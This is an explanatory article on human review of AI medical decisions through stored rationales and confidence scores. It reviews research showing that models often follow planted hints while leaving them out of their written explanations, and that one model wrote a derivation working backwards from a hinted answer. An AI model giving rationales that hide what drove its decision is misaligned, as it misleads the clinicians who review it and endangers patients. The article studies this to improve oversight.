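# Human review of AI medical decisions through stored rationales and confidence scores

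## What is stored with each decision, and who reviews it

Some medical services use a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, to make or draft decisions about patients. The model may sort patients by urgency (triage), answer a patient's message or renew a prescription, as in a pilot in Utah. Some of these services store each decision with a written reason and a number for how likely the decision is to be right, so that a clinician can check the decision before it takes effect or audit it afterwards.

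The *decision record* is everything the service stores about one decision. It includes the *rationale*, which is the text that gives the reason for the decision, and the *confidence score*, which is a number. The *reviewer* is the clinician or trained operator who checks the decision against its record. How much a reviewer can catch depends mainly on what the record contains and when the reviewer opens it.

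### One renewal, field by field

The record below is invented, and a real service may keep more or less information. A 61-year-old woman takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can raise blood potassium. Too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so her clinic's protocol requires a blood test from the past twelve months before anyone renews the prescription. She asks for a renewal through the clinic's app.

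| Field | What the service stores |
|---|---|
| Patient answers | Takes 20 mg once a day; no dizziness, cough or swelling; no new medicines. In the free-text box: "Dr. Osei already said I should stay on this." |
| Chart data retrieved | Medication list; last blood pressure 128/78; potassium 4.4 mmol/L and normal kidney function, both from a test 14 months ago |
| Output | Renew lisinopril 20 mg, 90 tablets |
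| Rationale | "Blood pressure is at target. Potassium and kidney function were normal on the most recent test. The patient reports no side effects and no new medicines. Renewal is appropriate." |
| Confidence score | 0.94 |
| Model and prompt version | The model's name and version, version 12 of the clinic's instructions to it, and the time |
| Reviewer's action | Approved without changes, with the reviewer's name and the time |

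The renewal is a mistake. The blood test is two months too old for the protocol, and the record omits a worse problem. Six weeks ago the patient went to an emergency department, where a test measured her potassium at 5.9 mmol/L (the usual upper limit is about 5). The hospital's letter reached the clinic as a scanned page, and the search that collects chart data for the model missed it. The model should have handed the case to a clinician (*escalation*), who would have repeated the test before renewing anything.

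The patient's answers and the retrieved chart data are the model's inputs. It helps to store them exactly as the model received them, because the chart will have changed by the time an auditor opens it. But nothing in this record points to the hospital letter, so only a reviewer who opens the full chart will find it.

A clinic can use the version field to trace a run of similar errors to one model or one set of instructions, but not to replay a decision exactly. Developers have long lowered a setting called temperature to make a model's output more repeatable. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove that setting whenever the model reasons before answering, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any value below 1. The same inputs may therefore lead to a renewal on one run and an escalation on another.

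A confidence score of 0.94 is supposed to mean that about 94 of every 100 decisions with that score are right, but whether it does depends on how the service calculates it. The last field is also limited, because "approved" records only a click and looks the same whether the reviewer spent four minutes reading the chart or four seconds reading the summary.

### Where the rationale comes from

The four sentences in the rationale field could have come about in quite different ways, and nothing in their wording gives away which.

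The stored rationale may be reasoning the model wrote before it answered, or an explanation the clinic requested after the decision. It may also be a summary returned by the company that runs the model, which kept the original reasoning hidden. Language models produce text piece by piece, each piece depending on what precedes it, so reasoning written before the decision can influence it. An explanation requested afterward played no part in the decision, which had already been made. A careful service would record which of these it is storing.

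Most clinics will not have a free choice of what to store. A clinic that rents a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can store only what the company's programming interface (API) returns, and according to their autumn 2026 developer documentation, none of the three returns the full reasoning text of its hosted reasoning models.

*Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to the reasoning feature, says that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." The clinic gets either an empty field or a summary written by a different model from the one that made the decision. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the clinic can send back to continue a conversation but cannot read. Current Claude models leave the field empty by default, and the clinic has to ask for the summary. Claude Opus 4.6 returned summaries by default once a developer had switched reasoning on.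 A clinic that moved from Opus 4.6 to a later model without changing its settings would therefore start storing blank rationales, possibly without anyone noticing for a while.

A clinic cannot rely on getting the model's reasoning by asking for it in the answer. Anthropic warns that several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, may refuse requests that try to draw out their internal reasoning in the reply. The clinic can presumably still ask for a short justification, but it would then be storing an explanation written for a reader.

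OpenAI takes much the same position in its guide to reasoning models. The API returns the reasoning in an unreadable form and provides a summary only on request. Some organisations must verify their identity with OpenAI before they can use summaries with the latest models. The guide includes a sample response to the question of what the capital of France is. Its summary consists of four first-person sentences about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm. The summary reads like a record of someone thinking, but a customer cannot compare it with the original reasoning. In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, OpenAI cites safety as its reason for showing only summaries. Anthropic cites the prevention of misuse.

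Google returns only the final output by default. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, a developer can switch on summaries of the reasoning, but the reasoning itself comes only as an encrypted signature. Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes the summaries as abbreviated output of the thinking process. It describes Google's console, Agent Studio, as showing the "full thinking process" in one passage and a summary in another. A clinic that plans to rely on Agent Studio should find out which it shows.

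A clinic that asks for summaries may not get one every time. Google notes that the summary can be empty when a request is too simple to need much reasoning, and Claude can skip the reasoning step on simple requests. Most prescription renewals are simple, so the clinic in the example might get summaries for its difficult cases but not for many of its routine ones. For those, it would have to request explanations afterwards or leave the field blank.

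The exception is a model that the clinic or a contractor runs on its own machines. Anyone can download and host OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks hosts to return the full reasoning text by default, which it does not offer for its own hosted models. A clinic that uses such a model can store everything the model wrote before its answer, but it takes on the work of running the model and gives up whatever advantage the best hosted models have.

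The companies also limit what can go into the confidence score. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (*token*) that could come next, and a score could be based on these token probabilities. OpenAI tells developers not to request them unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow that setting. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so a clinic using either can have token probabilities for a decision or a summary of the reasoning behind it, but apparently not both. OpenAI states that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not allow "none" either, so if the same rule applies to them, they offer no token probabilities.

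When customers reach Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, Anthropic ignores requests for token probabilities and leaves the field empty. Google's guides to Gemini's reasoning do not make clear whether its models provide them. Without token probabilities, the confidence score in the record must come from another source, perhaps the model itself, which can write "0.94" when asked how sure it is.

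### When the reviewer looks

The most cautious arrangement is for a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, sort medical uses of language models into four levels, from L0, where the model only explains general medical facts, to L3, the highest, where it can plan and use other software under supervision. In the paper's example of L3, the model assembles earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for a person to approve.

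For the lisinopril renewal, prior approval is the only arrangement that guarantees someone a chance to stop the prescription before it goes out. It can prevent any error the reviewer can recognise. However, a clinician must spend time on every case, including the large majority that presumably need no correction, and patients who may be down to their last few tablets have to wait.

An audit happens after the decision has taken effect. The clinic might review a sample of the month's renewals, and if the lisinopril case is in it, a reviewer can phone the patient, cancel what remains of the prescription and order a blood test. That may well be soon enough, since a raised potassium level does not always do harm at once. But the patient has to be in the sample. Suppose the clinic renews 5,000 prescriptions a month, its search misses an important letter in 2% of them, and auditors check 250 at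 random. On average, they will check about 5 of the 100 affected renewals. The audit does not help the other 95 patients until the clinic repairs the search. An audit mainly prevents an error from being repeated, and only if the auditors open the chart and notice the letter that the search missed.

In the third arrangement, the model decides most cases alone and clinicians see only those it escalates. It might escalate a case because of a low confidence score, a symptom in the patient's answers, or a drug on a restricted list. Review can prevent harm only in the escalated cases. If the clinic escalates everything that scores below 0.90, the lisinopril renewal goes through at 0.94 and no clinician opens the record. Score-based escalation lets through *confident errors*, which are wrong decisions with high scores.

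How much these differences matter depends on how quickly a decision takes effect. A renewal usually goes through a pharmacy, which leaves some hours to cancel it. Triage leaves much less time. If the model tells a man with chest pain to wait for a routine appointment, he may follow that advice immediately, and a later audit would be too late to help him. A reply to a patient's message falls in between, because the clinic can send a correction, but the patient may already have read the original.

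A service can also combine these arrangements, such as prior approval for high-risk drugs, escalation for the rest, and an audit of a sample of the decisions the model made alone. The reviewer's task changes with each. Someone approving a renewal in advance has the current chart and can still ask the patient a question. An auditor works from stored inputs that may be weeks old, but may know the outcome. Knowing the outcome helps the auditor judge the decision, but it can also make an error look more obvious than it was at the time.

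### Convincing reasons and real ones

Suppose the clinic reruns the lisinopril case several times without the patient's remark that Dr. Osei had told her to stay on the drug. Each time, the model escalates the case because the blood test is too old. When the clinic puts the remark back, the model renews the prescription. The remark seems to have changed the decision, although the stored rationale does not mention it.

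That rationale is *plausible*, meaning that a clinician would find it convincing. It covers the blood pressure, the potassium and the side effects, which a doctor would want to know about. It is not *faithful*, because it leaves out what drove the decision. A faithful rationale for the same renewal would have read something like "The blood test is older than the protocol allows. I am renewing because the patient writes that her doctor has already agreed." Few clinicians would accept that, and the reviewer would probably have stopped the renewal.

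The less convincing text would therefore have been more useful. Plausibility and faithfulness are independent, though a rationale will have both when the model works from the right facts and reports them accurately. A reviewer can judge plausibility by reading the rationale, but the text alone cannot establish faithfulness, which depends on how the model produced the output. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) draws a similar line between the reasoning a response expresses and the process that produced it, and cautions that a coherent rationale cannot be assumed to describe that process.

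A reviewer with the record open may be asking any of three questions, and they call for different work.

To check whether the decision is right, the reviewer has to judge the case from the chart and, if necessary, from the patient. The rationale is optional for this. A clinician who had never seen it could open the chart, find the emergency department's letter and refuse the renewal.

Checking whether the stated facts match the chart is closer to clerical work. The blood pressure matches. "Normal on the most recent test" matches the data the model received but not the chart, so a reviewer who compares the rationale only with the stored inputs will pass it. The rationale also omits the age of the blood test, and checking each stated fact will not reveal that omission. In the research on long generated texts that Jiang and colleagues reviewed, omission was more common than fabrication, and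 they found early signs of the same pattern in clinical material.

*Why did the model decide as it did?* A reviewer can answer the other two questions without answering this one. If the hospital's potassium result had been normal, the renewal might have done no harm, but the model would still have let a patient's remark override the protocol, and it could do so again for the next patient who writes something similar. Of the three answers, this is the one that would tell a clinic what to expect in cases it has not yet seen.

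Existing methods are also worst at answering this question. Medical educators have tools for scoring the reasoning in doctors' notes, and raters using one of them, R-IDEA, reached an agreement of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But R-IDEA measures how well the reasoning is written down, as Jiang and colleagues point out, and such tools are generally built on the assumption that the writer is giving a meaningful account of their own thinking. Tests built for language models have a similar gap. MedR-Bench, with 1,453 patient cases, compares a model's written reasoning with reference reasoning drawn from published case reports, which does not show whether the written steps led to the answer. The review found only one study that directly tested whether the stated reasons drove a clinical answer, and it used multiple-choice questions. There may be others, since one person screened the sources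 and the search was not exhaustive, but this is little evidence for trusting the rationale field to explain why a model gave its answer.

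## Whether the written rationale shows what drove the decision

The wording of a rationale doesn't show whether the model relied on the facts it cites. Researchers test this by changing one thing, such as a finding in the case or a line of the reasoning, then running the model again and comparing the results. Rerunning the lisinopril case without the patient's remark about Dr. Osei was a small experiment of this kind.

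People who build medical AI often assume that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used this reasoning text, known as *chain of thought*. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 had a method or a safety argument that would fail if this assumption were false.

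### Removing a finding that the rationale cites

If a normal potassium result is the reason for a renewal, the model should not renew when that result is missing. The removal test checks each stated reason this way. A researcher asks the model for an answer and the findings behind it, deletes one of those findings from the case, and asks again. If the answer changes, the researcher counts the finding as a real reason. The researcher then restores that finding and removes the next one.

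Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and backed each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED". The answer changed after only 10% of these replacements for ChatGPT, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude.

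The test did not always remove a stated reason completely, so this result does not establish that nine in ten of the stated reasons played no part in the decision. The paper's sample question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and white blood cells containing microbes, which point to a rare inherited immune disorder. The test deletes the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections", but the model can still read in the next sentence that the boy has been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections".

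Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals helped more often than they hurt, and infer that the models probably wrote the steps to justify answers they already had. For ChatGPT, a removal turned a wrong answer into a right one 31% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one only 5% of the time. But ChatGPT originally got only 8 of the 100 questions wrong, so the 31% is based on 8 questions and the 5% on 92. Overall, the removals lowered its accuracy from 92% to 90%.

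Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 exam questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers calculated the share whose removal changed that answer. They call this the Causal Faithfulness Score:

$$\mathrm{CFS}(q,m)=\frac{\left|\{c\in C : A(q\setminus c)\neq A(q)\}\right|}{|C|}$$

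Here *q* is the question, *m* is the model and *C* is the set of concepts the model cites. *A(q)* is the model's answer to the full question, and *A(q∖c)* is its answer after the researchers remove concept *c*.

The worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had a history of lithium exposure and alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, predicted that tests would probably show low parathyroid hormone, a feature of the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome. It cited five concepts.

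| Concept removed | Answer afterwards | Counts as a real reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal physical features | Same | No |
| Heart defect | Different | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | Same | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism (too little parathyroid hormone) | Different | Yes |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60.

The last two rows are odd because the case description, as the paper prints it, mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome nor hypoparathyroidism, although low parathyroid hormone is one of the answer options. The model inferred both, so it is unclear what the researchers removed or why the answer changed. The model's answer to this question may simply have been unstable. When Bolla and colleagues reworded the question in three ways without removing anything, GPT-4o-mini gave a different answer to one version.

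Models also change their answers when the question stays the same. To measure this, the researchers asked each model each question ten times. The table compares how often an answer differed from the model's usual one with how often a removal changed the answer.

| Model | Different answer with nothing removed | Different answer after removing a cited concept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
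| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 28% |

For OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, removing a cited concept changed the answer about as often as asking the same question again. For MedGemma and DeepSeek-R1, removing a concept changed the answer much more often than repeating the question did, so the removals evidently had some effect. The comparison is rough because the ten repeat runs used a temperature of 0.7, which allows some variation, and the paper does not make clear whether the removal runs used the same setting.

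Across all six models, removing a cited concept changed the answer for 23.3% of the concepts. The score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398), which seems surprising. Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut and then give a convincing explanation for it.

That may be part of the explanation, but inconsistent answers would produce the same gap. A model tends to answer more consistently on questions it gets right, and a consistent answer is more likely to stay the same after a removal. In all six models, the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its removal score (a correlation of −0.47 overall). The researchers interpret this as a sign of stable shortcuts, but easy questions also tend to contain more clues than are needed to answer them.

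### When one finding would have been enough

Suppose the patient in the lisinopril case had also reported swollen lips, a danger sign with this drug. The swelling and the out-of-date blood test would each be a good reason to escalate. If a researcher deletes the swelling, the model still escalates because of the blood test. If the researcher instead deletes the test date, the model still escalates because of the swelling. The removal score is 0 out of 2, even though the model may have used both reasons.

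An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model could reach it from the remaining findings, but the model may still have used the removed finding when it was present. This is a serious problem for tests based on exam questions, which usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. For example, removing the infections from the question about the boy with silver hair still leaves his hair and his telltale white blood cells as clues.

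Researchers could remove findings in combination, but five findings give 31 possible combinations, and each needs several runs to allow for chance. Afolabi et al. and Bolla et al. both removed one item at a time and left combinations to future work.

The same kind of redundancy can occur inside the model. Barez and colleagues give the example of the square root of 144, which a model may have memorised and may also be able to calculate. If someone deletes the written step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12, perhaps because another route takes over when one is blocked. The deleted step could still have described a route the model was using.

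The objection matters less for approvals than for escalations. A model following the clinic's protocol may renew lisinopril only if *every* condition holds, including a recent blood test, so removing any one of them should stop the renewal. If the rationale cites a normal potassium result and the model still renews with no potassium result in its inputs, something is wrong, regardless of its other reasons. Escalation needs only one reason, so the clinic learns little if the model still escalates after one reason is removed. Exam questions don't have a rule that every condition must hold, which is one reason for a clinic to rerun its own cases during an audit instead of relying on published scores.

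### Changing a detail in the case

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details as well as deleting them, and examined the reasoning text along with the answer. When asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model chose acetazolamide again, and its reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness. The drug may well be the best of the four options in both cases, but the second rationale is about a different illness from the one in the question.

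The researchers repeated this with other details, changing "mild" to "severe", "reports" to "does not report", or the patient's age or sex. The results cover 10,615 runs on 11 open models.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The paper's main result, the 72.9%, is easy to read too much into. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. So in most cases the model had no reason to change its answer, and it may have had little reason to mention the new detail. If an edit changes a patient's age from 45 to 75 but the right drug stays the same, a short rationale can leave out the age and still describe the decision accurately.

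Xu and colleagues had another language model judge the reasoning by its meaning, in case it had expressed the new details in other words. The figure barely changed, to 74.3%. But they accept that their word-matching count cannot detect cases where a model processed the new detail and treated it as irrelevant without mentioning it.

The 16.6% is arguably the more worrying number for a reviewer, because in those cases the edit changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention what had changed. These cases account for about 85% of changed answers. The clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers and agreed that 10 were harmful. In one, a patient who appeared to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was reclassified as non-urgent after the researchers changed a demographic detail.

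Some of these changes may reflect a general sensitivity to edits. Across the full set of edits, the models changed their answers about as often after harmless ones, such as an added remark about the patient's coffee drinking, as after clinically meaningful ones. A model that changes its answer because of a remark about coffee may not have been responding to the clinical significance of the patient's age either. Even so, the reviewer would have had no warning of this from the rationale.

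The results also come from small models. The 11 open models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the leading hosted models are generally thought to be much larger. The study also included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researchers stored only their answers, so the study can't show how often their reasoning would have mentioned the new details.

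### Editing the reasoning itself

A researcher can also keep the case the same and alter the model's written reasoning, then have the model continue from the altered text. If the reasoning drives the answer, damaging it should lead to worse answers.

Xu and colleagues cut the models' reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, altered numbers and inserted irrelevant sentences. Accuracy stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original for 11 of the 14 models. They also asked nine of the open models to answer without writing any reasoning, and the typical model did about as well as it had with reasoning.

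They call such reasoning "decorative" because it does not drive the choice of answer. They distinguish it from *unfaithful* reasoning, which misdescribes what drove the answer. They also accept that decorative reasoning may still help a reader check the result.

The claim that the written reasoning has no effect on the answer is uncertain, because the model still had the whole question and could work out the answer again. Some of the edits to the reasoning were also very mild. One inserted a remark about the order of operations in arithmetic, which would rarely change a diagnosis.

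In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of two models that answer questions about medical images. They changed exactly one clinical fact, for example from present to absent, so that the text supported a different answer. They then made the model answer immediately, without further reasoning. LLaVA-Med's answer matched the edited text in 73.5% of cases, and MedGemma's did in 61.6%.

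When the researchers presented the same edited text as outside evidence, the shares fell to 33.3% and 55.9%. Where the text appears evidently affects the result, and so does the kind of fact edited. Both models were least likely to follow an edit that swapped left and right.

The two results are less contradictory than they look because Xu and colleagues let the models recover from the damage, and Bhowal and colleagues did not. Forcing a change into the written reasoning can change the answer, at least in these two models. It is harder to establish whether the unedited reasoning influenced the original answer, since the model might have reached the same conclusion from the image alone.

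Most clinics could not run this test on a hosted reasoning model, because they do not receive the full reasoning text. The test also does not apply to an explanation the clinic requests after the decision.

### Planting a hint

The hint test comes closest to what happened with Dr. Osei. A researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the rationale mentions the hint.

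Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question that stated a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, accuracy fell sharply because Claude chose the hinted answer in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Explanations that mention the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 51% |
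| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 0% |

Claude was more open about the hints, but it followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. A mention would still have been useful in a clinic, because the reviewer would have known what to check.

The zeros may partly reflect how the test was run. The researchers used software that searched for set phrases such as "the hint suggests", which can miss subtler acknowledgements. They also limited the explanation to two to four sentences, which leaves little room for anything beyond the medical argument. Most clinics probably want short rationales too, so the limit makes the test harsher and more realistic.

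A line that is labelled as a hint and states the correct answer is also close to an instruction, and these models learn to follow instructions. A patient's remark that her doctor has already agreed is less direct. Another cue had almost no effect on the same models. After seeing examples in which the correct answer was always option B, they wrongly chose B in at most 2% of cases. Barez and colleagues describe earlier tests in which a similar cue cut the accuracy of the much older GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%.

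Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran the test more widely, on 11 models and general exam questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 runs. The rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaving aside a Qwen model that reached 57.1% in very few runs. Claude Opus 4, from the same company as Sonnet, mentioned the hint in only 7% of its runs, so a clinic cannot assume much from who developed a model.

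One of these hints, which is quite like the patient's remark, was that a user who is usually correct believes in a particular answer. Across the models given this type of hint, 45.5% of answers followed the suggestion and only 43.6% of the explanations mentioned it.

Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, and they said they had in 99.4% of replies. He concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The evidence does not establish this, because the hint was apparently still in the conversation when he asked, so a model could have found it then and agreed.

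A clinic could tell the model to report anything that could influence it. When Mehta tried an instruction of this kind, every explanation mentioned the hint, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. In a separate test with no hints, 68.2% of the replies were counted as reporting one. That figure may be too high, because the software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted replies that said there was no hint. The loss of accuracy is reason enough to test such an instruction before adding it.

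### Can a rationale be faithful if it leaves out the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test is too strict. A language model performs many calculations at once, and a few sentences cannot describe them all. To them, a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete but still accurate in what it includes.

The researchers tested this mainly on three small open models with general reasoning questions. The models did badly by the usual standard: when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the rationales failed to mention it, whatever the type of hint. The researchers then replaced each of those rationales with three dots. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one it changed 60% of the time. The reasoning had therefore affected the answer in a good number of cases, even though it left out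 the hint.

They also find that a hint can act through the reasoning. For example, Dr. Osei's remark might lead the model to write "normal on the most recent test" instead of "the test is out of date", and that statement might then lead it to renew. The reviewer would see a statement that did contribute to the decision, but not the remark that prompted it.

They also argue that a model that omits a hint once may mention it on another attempt. In close to 90% of cases, one of the small models mentioned a professor's suggestion in at least one of 16 rationales. The other two did so in less than 50% of cases. The models rarely mentioned hints hidden in the formatting, however many attempts they had.

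This is less reassuring for a clinic, which stores one rationale per decision. If a model has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint each time, 16 attempts will produce at least one mention about 89% of the time ($1-0.87^{16}\approx 0.89$), but 87% of the individual rationales would still omit it.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, and they do not expect a rationale to describe every internal calculation. But they require it to include the factors critical to the answer, and a hint that reverses the answer is clearly one.

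In another case, the written reasoning was misleading, not just incomplete. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4 and included some invented arithmetic. When the researchers traced its internal activity, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint instead of following the steps it wrote.

Part of this dispute is about the word "faithful". In the looser sense, a rationale is faithful if the reasons it gives played some part in the decision, even if it omits a hint that tipped it. The stricter sense requires the rationale to name whatever tipped the decision, which suits clinical review better. A reviewer who reads about the patient's blood pressure and potassium, but nothing about Dr. Osei, will miss the reason the protocol failed, even if every sentence in the rationale had some influence.

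It is still unclear how far these results apply to the models that clinics can rent now. Training a model to reason at length seems to help. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. In 2026, developers generally described the reasoning of their newer models as useful for catching misbehaviour but not as a complete account of what drives an answer. But they were mostly describing the full reasoning, which a clinic that rents a model does not receive.

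### Errors that a rationale can still expose

A rationale can be useful even if the model did not follow it. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches the right diagnosis because the case resembles ones in its training data, and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but a doctor can check it against the patient. But a good explanation also makes a wrong decision easier to accept.

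Invented facts are the easiest errors to catch. Suppose the lisinopril rationale had included a normal potassium result from last month. The model's inputs contain no such result, so a reviewer who compares the rationale with the inputs will see the error at once. The clinic would not want the invented result in the patient's record, whether or not it influenced the decision.

Missed chart data is harder for a reviewer to find, and the rationale's wording affects whether they find it. A reviewer who reads "Potassium 4.4, tested 14 months ago" can see that the test is too old and may search for a newer one and find the hospital's letter. "Normal on the most recent test" would not reveal the test's age. Rationales are more useful when they include dates and values, and even more useful when each claim links to a chart entry.

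Reviewers also need to decide for themselves what a rationale should include. Jiang and colleagues describe a test with five difficult cases written by clinicians, in which the models satisfied 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those essential to safety. A rationale may therefore include many relevant details but omit the most important one. For lisinopril, a reviewer could first look for the potassium result, the kidney result and the date of each.

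A rationale can also show that the model has misapplied a guideline. If the rationale had included "The blood test is within the two-year limit", anyone who read that sentence and knew the clinic's protocol would have spotted the mistake. The clinic could then have searched its other records for the same phrase to find more renewals with the same error, which it could not do if the records contained only "approved".

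A false statement in the rationale is a reason to check the decision, but it does not prove that the decision is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in their written steps and then continue as if they had corrected it. In one example, a model gives the long side of a triangle as 16, later uses the correct value of 13 without comment, and gets the right answer. A reviewer who finds a wrong potassium value in a rationale therefore still has to check the chart before deciding whether to stop the renewal.

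## What the confidence score measures

The lisinopril renewal was wrong despite its confidence score of 0.94. That error alone does not discredit the score, because a clinic should expect about 6 in every 100 decisions with that score to be wrong. To judge the score, the clinic has to find out how the service produces it and how often decisions with similar scores are right.

### Three ways to get a score

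The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model. The clinic can instruct the model to add a number from 0 to 100 to its answer, or send a second request that shows it the answer and asks for a rating. Either method costs little and works with any model. But the model writes this number the same way it writes the rest of its text, and the number need not match how often the model is right. Some models give the same high number almost every time. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports that, in a test on children's wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images.

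A service can instead read the probability that the model assigned to its answer. Suppose the model has to reply with one word, "renew" or "escalate". Just before it writes the word, it gives each option a raw score, and a standard formula turns the raw scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the raw score of option *k*, and the sum runs over all the options. If "renew" has a raw score of 4.00 and "escalate" has 1.25, the probability of "renew" is 0.94.

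Reading the probability a model assigned to its answer takes almost no extra computation, but many hosted reasoning models do not provide it. It is also suitable only for short answers. A reply to a patient's message contains dozens of words, and a low probability for one of them may only mean that the model could have phrased the advice differently. When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning may already have reached "renew" before it writes the final word. The probability of that word could then be close to 1, even if the reasoning was doubtful.

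The third way is to send the model the same case several times and count how often the answers agree. If 19 of 20 runs end in "renew", the score is 0.95. This needs no token probabilities, but it takes about 20 times as much computation as a single run. When the answers are free text, someone has to decide whether two differently worded replies give the same advice. The main weakness is that a model can make the same mistake every time, as it could in the lisinopril case, where all 20 runs would lack the hospital's letter.

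### Calibration and discrimination

A score has good *calibration* if it matches the observed accuracy, so that about 90% of the decisions with a score of 90% are right. It has good *discrimination* if right decisions get higher scores than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

The table shows ten invented renewals, of which seven are right.

| Confidence score | Decisions | Right | Share right | Gap between score and share right | Squared errors, added up |
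|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the decisions into groups with similar scores, often ten groups of equal width, and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

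The *n* decisions are split into *M* groups. For each group $B_m$, acc is the share of decisions that are right and conf is the average score. Larger groups count for more. For the ten renewals, the error is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12, so the scores are off by 12 percentage points on average.

The *Brier score* needs no groups. It compares each score $c_i$ with the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared differences:

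$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

A right decision with a score of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The total for the ten renewals is 2.19, and about 40% of it comes from the one wrong decision scored at 0.95. Dividing the total by ten gives a Brier score of 0.219. Lower is better, and a model that gave every decision a score of 0.50 would get 0.25.

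The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) measures discrimination. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of the right decisions and what share of the wrong ones score above it. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in W}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

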